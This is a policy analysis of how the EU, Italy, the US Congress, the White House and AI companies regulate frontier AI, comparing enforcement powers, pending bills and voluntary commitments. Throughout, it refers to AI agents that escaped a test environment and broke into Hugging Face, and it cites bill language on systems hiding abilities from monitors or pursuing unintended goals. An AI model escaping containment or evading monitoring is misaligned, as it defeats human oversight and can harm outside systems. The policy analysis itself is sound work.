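Reports also conflict on how many companies received questions. Euractiv and the Mondaq briefing say more than 30 were asked about copyright and training data alone, while Borak and Boursorama give that figure as the total for all subjects. Virkkunen later said about 10 companies were asked about safety and about 20 about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures add up to about 30, so that number is probably the total for all subjects.

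The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training content or had not answered informal questions. In the safety requests, the Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

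Later that month, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that the Commission had opened an investigation into Anthropic and OpenAI. This was probably not a new step, because the article listed the same topics as the August requests.

The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of requests on Friday 6 November, with specific questions about their incidents. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, Uuk notes. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen explained the requests in Lisbon, saying that the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learnt of some cases from the press. The Commission was still analysing the replies to its first requests, and she said formal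 investigations were possible.

In its first four months of enforcement, the Commission appears to have used only the lowest of its four powers, which is to gather information. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November describes it as still doing this and mentions no evaluation, required measure or fine.

### Whether the EU can verify what developers declare

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the enforcement powers began. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* uses a broader count that includes everyone in the office who works on AI safety. If the unit had to examine all of the roughly ten companies that received safety questions, it would have fewer than four people for each.

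The civil society groups that want the EU to check developers' claims itself also want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, to remove models from the market and fine developers. Virkkunen concedes part of their case. TVN24 quotes her as saying that advanced models are increasingly difficult to assess and that assessing them takes great expertise and enough time. The Commission sent companies guidance on how outside evaluations should be done. This improves the tests, but developers still arrange them.

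Test results are the easiest claims for the Commission to check, because evaluators with access to the model can repeat the tests. Training compute is harder to check because it depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Evaluators can determine the number of parameters from the weights, but they can't reliably determine the amount of text. The Commission would need training logs and records of chip use, which the developer holds.

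Incidents are the hardest to check, because the developer may not know about them either. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing, as OpenAI was at first in the Hugging Face case. The threat of a fine may deter companies from lying about incidents, but they cannot report incidents they have not noticed.

The Commission also has a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for businesses that build on their models, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Outside experts can add to the 36 staff. Even with this help, the Commission is short of people and records, although its legal powers of access are broad.

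### Whether the EU can order a pause

The Commission can hold back a model's release on the EU market. No article expressly allows it to stop training, so it would have to interpret one of its other powers broadly to do that.

The Commission's most plausible basis for ordering a pause in development is its power under Article 93 to require risk reduction. Because providers must mitigate systemic risks from a model's development, the Commission could argue that the developer of a model already on sale must stop training it further until the weights are secure. But the Commission would first have to evaluate that model. The argument also barely applies to the developer's next model, the subject of most pause proposals, because of the Act's research exemption.

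Another possible argument rests on the interim measures. The August regulation gives keeping a model off the market as the main example of such a measure, but does not rule out others. The Commission would still need prima facie evidence that a model provider had broken the Act, and training a model is not in itself a breach.

According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the Act's rules while a model was being tested, but that they would apply if the model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers raise a strong objection. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face. The Commission's case is stronger for a model already on sale, because the research exemption no longer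 covers it. Even if courts accepted the official's reading, the Act would apply too late to prevent the escape.

The Commission has even less power over training outside the EU. The Act covers companies that place models on the EU market wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows, so the Commission can fine a Californian developer over a model it sells in Europe. But if the developer trains a model in Texas and never offers it in the EU, the Commission has no market access to withdraw, and it could not close the data centre without American help. The authorities could physically reach a data centre in France, but the Act contains no power to stop training there either, so the EU would have to pass a new law.

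The Commission could still pressure a developer to slow its research by threatening to exclude its products from the EU market, but the developer could refuse and give up its European sales.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT in 2023

A European regulator halted a leading AI service before the AI Act existed. On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which allows an authority to ban data processing temporarily or permanently.

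Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Beyond this fault, the Garante found that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and appeared to have no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

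The order took effect immediately, before OpenAI had presented a defence. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT for users in Italy. Some could still reach it through a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country.

On 11 April the Garante set out its conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to:

- publish a clear notice about its use of personal data;
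- base its use of data for training on consent or legitimate interest instead of a contract with the user;
- let people object to the use of their data, and have false information about them corrected or deleted;
- ask users in Italy to confirm their age, and submit a plan for proper age checks.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, about four weeks after the block began. The Garante let it return although the full system of age checks was not due until September. The conditions were specific enough for OpenAI to meet most of them with new notices, forms and settings. A regulator would find it much harder to write conditions for the return of a model it had withdrawn because nobody could show it was safe.

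The Garante continued its investigation. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and, according to press reports, annulled it a year later. The litigation was about the 2024 penalty, so it did not settle whether the four-week halt was lawful.

Italy could act alone because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU. OpenAI has since set one up in Ireland, whose regulator now leads most GDPR cases against it.

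The Italian halt restricted access to a finished model, as did the American order against Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026. It did not stop OpenAI from developing models, and customers elsewhere kept using ChatGPT. But the GDPR can restrict some training that the AI Act cannot, because training on personal data counts as processing it. In June 2024, Meta postponed its plan to train models on European users' public posts after a request from the Irish regulator, and it went ahead in 2025. During the delay, Meta could still train its models on all other data.

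## US congressional hearings and bills

A congressional committee can make an AI company's executives answer questions and hand over documents, but it cannot restrict the company's operations as the Garante restricted OpenAI's. For Congress to bind a company, the House and Senate must both pass a bill, and the president must sign it or two thirds of each chamber must override a veto.

### What a hearing can do

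Most witnesses appear voluntarily. If one refuses, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or produce documents. The chair, who belongs to the majority party, usually controls subpoenas, so a senator in the minority can write to a company but can't force it to reply. If a witness defies a subpoena, the chamber can vote to hold them in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. Congress can also ask a court to enforce the subpoena, but that can take months or years. Knowingly lying to a committee is a crime.

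The Supreme Court lets Congress use these powers only to seek information that could help it make law. Individuals may refuse to give evidence that could incriminate them, but companies have no such right and must produce their records.

A committee could therefore demand OpenAI's internal logs of the Hugging Face break-in, publish what it learnt and draft a bill based on it. It could not order OpenAI to stop a test, fine it for running one carelessly or enforce a promise an executive made while testifying.

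### Altman's licensing proposal

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the development of AI above a certain level of capability. Under his proposal, the agency could withdraw a licence from a company that broke its safety standards, and independent auditors would check compliance. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, instead asked Congress to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

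In September 2023, the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework that included a licensing body. Congress did not enact it. In May 2025, Altman told a different Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again on 29 September 2025, when they introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill would require government testing but not a licence. Some Democrats still support licensing. In October 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed requiring AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress to operate, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her plan as a framework, not an introduced bill.

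### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organized nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023 with Republican senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democratic senator Martin Heinrich. Executives, researchers, trade unionists and civil rights advocates spoke to senators in private. They did not testify under oath, and the public could read written statements but not follow the discussion. Schumer said that everyone at the first forum raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI.

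In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap. It recommended raising federal spending on non-military AI research to at least $32 billion a year and encouraged work on testing methods for the most capable models. It asked the Senate's committees to consider legislation on many subjects but contained no bill itself. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a general AI law.

### Inquiries after the Hugging Face break-in

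Axios reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, that Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI. The inquiry could be useful because the agreed scope of the outside investigation excluded OpenAI's safeguards, and a committee with subpoena power does not need the company's agreement on scope. But the inquiry could not itself impose any duty on OpenAI, and it had led to no law by early December.

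House members tried to use the incident to change the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law on frontier developers. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and to add rules on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In November, the bill was still in committee and its Democratic author was rewriting it.

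That month, more than two dozen House members from both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to assess the causes of future incidents and inform Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). As an informal group, the caucus has no subpoena power, so it will depend on what companies and agencies choose to tell it.

### Whether hearings prepare laws or replace them

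A hearing lets politicians show concern and companies endorse regulation in general terms without anyone having to vote on a bill. Altman's change of position shows how little such an endorsement can be worth. Schumer's forums are the best evidence that consultation can end up replacing legislation. He controlled the Senate's agenda and had support from both parties, yet after eight months of work he left the job of writing bills to the committees.

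The 2023 hearing did contribute to a bill. After questioning Altman, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote a framework and then, 28 months after the hearing, a testing bill that no longer included the licensing requirement.

The two House bills of July 2026 suggest that hearings matter less than either view implies. The file of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is date-stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. The FRONTIER Act developed from a draft published in June. That draft built on the work of a bipartisan House task force, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The incident therefore gave the sponsors an argument for bills they had already written. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, cited the incident in support of the bill in a statement from the Office of Rep.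 Lori Trahan.

Hearings probably do not prevent laws that Congress would otherwise pass, because the main obstacles come after the hearings. But they make it easier for Congress to appear active while those obstacles remain.

### What the four main bills would do

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme within 90 days of enactment. Developers above a compute threshold would have to take part, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists a penalty of at least $1 million a day for not complying. Developers might also have to hand over code, weights and training data on request, according to Policy Soup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview*.

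The bill would bar a developer from releasing a model until it had submitted the model for testing. This is weaker than a licence, because the developer would have to take part in testing but the model apparently would not have to pass. The developer could also continue to train the model and use it internally.

**The AI Kill Switch Act**, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers. It would cover systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to cut off users, stop the system's output and shut it down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days.

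*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the department could act against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the department must first determine that an incident has occurred. But the definition of an incident is broad. It includes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended conduct, as well as cases with no damage, such as a system hiding an ability from a monitoring mechanism or pursuing a goal that nobody intended.

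A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, but would have to obey the order while waiting for an answer. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The department could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill might still not apply, because OpenAI had never offered the main model to customers. Congress could close both gaps by covering internal models and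 ending the exclusion when a system escapes its test environment.

**The FRONTIER Act**, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would create the most detailed system of supervision. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and adds duties as companies grow:

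- All covered developers would publish a report when they deploy a new model and would tell a new Commerce Department official about critical safety incidents.
- Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish and follow a safety framework, and undergo a yearly audit.
- Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge continuously whether their precautions are good enough.

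"Good enough" here means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier could accept a larger risk from a more useful model. The developer would also choose and pay its verifier, as companies do with financial auditors. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether verifiers were independent, but the bill would need strict licensing rules to prevent developers from choosing lenient verifiers. The official in charge could raise the coverage thresholds but, as the summary is worded, could not lower them, so the bill would not cover a developer that built a dangerous model with too little compute to meet them.

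The July bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as one involving at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, so the two in succession could stop work for up to 135 days. The secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

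This power covers training, which neither the kill-switch bill nor the Energy Department bill expressly covers. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in as a loss of control, even though the model was unreleased. An emergency order would have been harder to justify, because the secretary would have had to show that the agents could cause harm on the required scale. Under the bill, any federal body could restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. That would limit improvised presidential action, but it conflicts with Lieu's plan to give a similar power to Homeland Security.

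In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is a serious gap in a system that relies on companies to notice and report their own incidents.

On 19 November Trahan outlined a revised version. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say the revision also expands incident reporting and requires disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. If the final text applies the July emergency power to the new category, the government could suspend a model because of its role in building a successor. That would be a development pause in law, though only for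 one developer's model and for a limited time.

The sponsors of the **SAFE AI Act**, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline of the bill the same day. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and civil penalties, as well as emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". How far that authority reaches will depend on whether the final text covers training and internal use. Senator Mark Warner uses the same name for a separate proposal on testing by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

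| Bill | Main duty | Regulator | Power to halt | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Take part in government tests | Department of Energy | No release without taking part | In Senate Commerce Committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Be able to shut systems down; report incidents | Department of Homeland Security | Shutdown or restriction after an incident | In House Homeland Security Committee |
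| FRONTIER Act, July version | Safety framework, audits, incident reports | Department of Commerce | Suspension of development, release or internal use for up to 90 days, renewable | In two House committees |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Adds duties on recursive self-improvement | Depends on final text | Depends on final text | Outline; no bill text |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety framework, incident reports, outside checks | Depends on final text | Emergency orders against dangerous models | Outline; no bill text |

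### Where bills stop

A bill normally needs a committee's approval before the full chamber votes on it, and no single committee handles all frontier AI bills. The FRONTIER Act went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and the kill-switch bill went to Homeland Security. The House version of the Sanders-Casar bill to pause advanced AI went to Oversight and Government Reform, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

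Because of this division, a bill's supporters can sit on a different committee from the one considering it. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of Energy and Commerce, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Lieu's bill is not before his committee, but Guthrie could add similar language to the FRONTIER Act.

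In the Senate, opponents can block most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Budget bills need only a simple majority, but Senate rules exclude provisions that have little to do with spending or revenue, which would rule out most safety duties. A permitting bill with provisions on data centres' energy costs cleared the 60-vote threshold on 9 November, when the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That bill concerned infrastructure and household costs, however, and a bill that restricts AI developers may not attract the same majority.

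All pending bills expire when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. The lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and that date, already includes the annual defence bill and hearings on Nvidia's chip exports. Lawmakers often attach smaller measures to the defence bill because Congress almost always passes it. The House leaders of both parties support using it to restrict chip exports. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that Congress could also pass his kill-switch bill during the lame-duck session.

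The hardest bargaining concerns state law. In June, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a federal safety law that would block state laws on AI development for three years. The House Democratic commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but rejected the bar on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that some senior Republicans thought the bar too narrow and that House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the election.

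Trahan's November revision would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. This makes the revision easier for Democrats to support, but it removes much of what industry and Republicans wanted in return for federal duties. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes when Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December. In the Senate, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on another bill, but in October Hashim and Irwin described a deal as far off.

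### What the November 2026 midterms changed

Democrats won control of both chambers on 3 November. From January they will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 Senate seats, Lau and colleagues report. More than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote.

Hearings will change first. Democrats will chair the committees and control subpoenas, and they have indicated that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Hawley will lose whatever control over subpoenas he had in the majority, but his inquiry into OpenAI could continue with full powers if a Democratic chair adopted it. Blumenthal, his usual partner on AI, will be in the majority.

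The election also puts new advocates of regulation in influential positions. House Democrats elected Lieu as caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws as a state legislator, won a House seat. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, did not rule out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it because it would take work from their own committees. Responsibility for AI may therefore remain divided among committees under Democratic control.

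Democrats also disagree about which AI legislation to pass. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) argue that Democrats won with little consensus on AI. Some members want to pause advanced AI development or ban recursive self-improvement. Trahan and Jacobs propose supervision with emergency powers, and Lieu is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure. Hashim and colleagues call the prospects for federal legislation within a few months "grim", though they think the odds are "far from zero".

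Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, they will need four Republicans to end debate if all their own members agree. The president is a greater obstacle. The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a Trump veto.

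## US voluntary commitments

The United States has no general AI law, so successive presidents have asked AI companies for voluntary commitments. Officials and companies usually negotiate a short text, which the companies then sign in public. Each company decides how to carry out its commitments and, unless the text provides otherwise, judges whether it has done so. If it breaks one, officials can criticise it in public or threaten legislation, but they cannot fine it for the breach. A company can also withdraw without anyone's permission.

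Governments can obtain voluntary commitments in weeks, and companies can try different methods before a law requires a specific one. But a company that spends money to keep its commitments gains nothing over a competitor that signs and does little.

### What companies promised from 2023 to 2026

Seven companies made the first commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list eight promises. The companies would:

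- test models for dangerous abilities, using both their own staff and outsiders;
- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights from theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help users recognise AI-generated audio and images;
- publish their models' abilities and limits;
- research harms to society;
- work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

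The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it exempted GPT-4 and other existing products. For the September signatories, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best. Neither version assigned anyone to check compliance or required a company to stop work on a model.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its severe risks below the level they considered intolerable. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments, and the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework defining that level by the next summit, in February 2025. However, each company sets its own level and can change it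 later.

Compliance was uneven. xAI had only a draft framework by the deadline and completed it in August 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety report weeks later. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about testing. Google said it had kept its commitments, and no authority had the power to settle the dispute.

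Under the third set of commitments, companies give a government body access to their models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models, with CAISI leading the evaluations, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The immediate cause was officials' alarm at how well Anthropic's Mythos could find software flaws, as The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) explains.

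CAISI's testers can find problems that the developer missed or would prefer not to disclose. But the agreements give CAISI no power to block a release, and the public learns only what CAISI or the company chooses to publish. The administration also held talks with developers in August 2026 on rules for frontier models. Smaller developers complained that Washington was keeping those rules private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Without seeing the rules, outsiders cannot judge whether a company has followed them.

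| Commitments | Signatories | Main promise | Who checks | Promise to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 16 by July 2024 | Testing, security and public reporting | Nobody assigned | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | 16 at launch | A published safety framework with risk limits | Mainly the company | No development or release above the company's own limit |
| CAISI agreements, 2024 and 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI | Government access to models for testing | CAISI | None announced |
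| White House Accord, 2026 | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls and outside audits | An auditor and a committee of the company's board | None |

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the 2023 commitments.

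The text fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of it, including four "layers of controls and audits":

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
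- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The monitoring starts during training, earlier than most of the AI Act's duties, so it would have been relevant to the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face break-in. But the text does not name an ability or test result that would oblige a company to stop training. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text also does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can therefore define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

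In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investment for security risks, criticises the accord's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, and the negotiator says any government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could prove such a statement false. The accord is a little firmer than this criticism suggests, since the signatories say near the end that their companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. However, they do not say how much monitoring is enough.

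AI Central's blog post *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the signatories already did everything the accord asks and had publicly demanded stricter rules that same month. Anthropic had indeed called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. The text is probably weaker because all six companies had to accept it, so the least willing could block any stricter duty. The post also suggests that the large developers want to turn the accord into law later, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the same controls. This is possible, since the accord says codification may eventually make sense. For now, though, the accord imposes no costs on companies that did not sign it.

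The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. That could cause legal trouble, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when officials met representatives of the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the dates in the White House's statement:

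| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for implementing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

In early December none of these dates had passed, so the public could not yet judge compliance. The dates make the accord easier to check, for example by whether a company has an auditor on 31 December. They also suggest that at least some signatories did not yet have all four layers, contrary to the blog's claim. However, companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may have little to audit against at first. The board committee's date is only an aim, and the statement as CNA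 reports it does not require anyone to publish an auditor's findings.

### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues measured the public evidence that the 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments had kept them. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got one point for an indicator if its own publications contained enough evidence. The researchers counted material gathered by the end of 2024 and ignored press reports and leaks. Two of them separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

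The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues think the commitments better matched the first group's existing business practices.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, got no points for it, and only Anthropic described an insider-threat programme. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws had the second-lowest average, 34%, which is odd because companies have good reason to advertise such rewards. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, because of their testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute.

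The highest average was 92%, for marking AI-generated audio and images, but many companies got full points because they made no such models. Those companies received four of the 30 available points automatically. Palantir, which sells data analysis software, got 11 points, or 37%. Without the automatic points, it would have seven out of 26, or 27%. The overall average therefore somewhat overstates how well the companies did.

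In other respects the scores may be too low. A company scored zero when the researchers found no adequate public evidence that it had kept a promise, even if it had kept it. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing information. A company with excellent security could score zero because it had good reason not to describe its defences against theft in detail.

The researchers also gave points for helpful steps even when a company's other actions worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also can't show whether a company acted because of its promise, since it might have tested its models anyway.

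A high score in the study guaranteed little. OpenAI received one, but about 18 months after the study's cut-off date, its agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. The study checked whether companies tested their models for dangerous abilities, but none of its 30 indicators covered whether they could contain a model during such a test, because the companies had not clearly promised that in their 2023 commitments.

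Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has fulfilled them, fit each company's role in the industry, and require public reports, perhaps after six months. The accord's December milestones partly meet the first recommendation. A public report from each signatory would let outsiders check the rest.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic made a more demanding promise than any in the White House texts. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards required at each level of model ability. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training or hold back the model until they were. Anthropic itself would judge whether a model had reached a level and whether the safeguards were ready.

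The promise always had exceptions. The first version allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless race by a rogue state. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic still acted on the policy in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons.

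Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic now says it would delay development if it had a significant lead over its competitors and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. If a competitor is close behind, the policy no longer requires Anthropic to stop. The new version instead relies on a published list of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

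Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training while others raced ahead. A pause by one careful company could leave the least careful developers to set the pace, and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic added that scientists could not yet tell clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and that a single company could not meet the highest security levels without government help.

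Critics replied that a promise to pause is useful precisely when competitors are close, because a company with a large lead loses little by waiting. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, found the change understandable but worried that without fixed thresholds that trigger a halt, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Kaplan's argument is strong as a prediction of what one company's pause would achieve, but weaker as a reason for breaking the promise, because Anthropic already had powerful competitors when it made the promise in 2023. Customers, employees and legislators may have relied on that promise. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed and which make no exception for a developer whose competitors are close behind.

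Anthropic nevertheless delayed training its next model in November 2026, when its own policy no longer clearly required it.

### Whether the FTC can enforce a promise

Consumer law can give a voluntary promise legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions. It does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

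The FTC has long used this power against companies that broke their privacy promises. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception under Section 5, so it obtains an order first and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. After the FTC accused Facebook of misleading users about who could see their data, Facebook accepted a binding order in 2012. The FTC then accused Facebook of violating that order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion.

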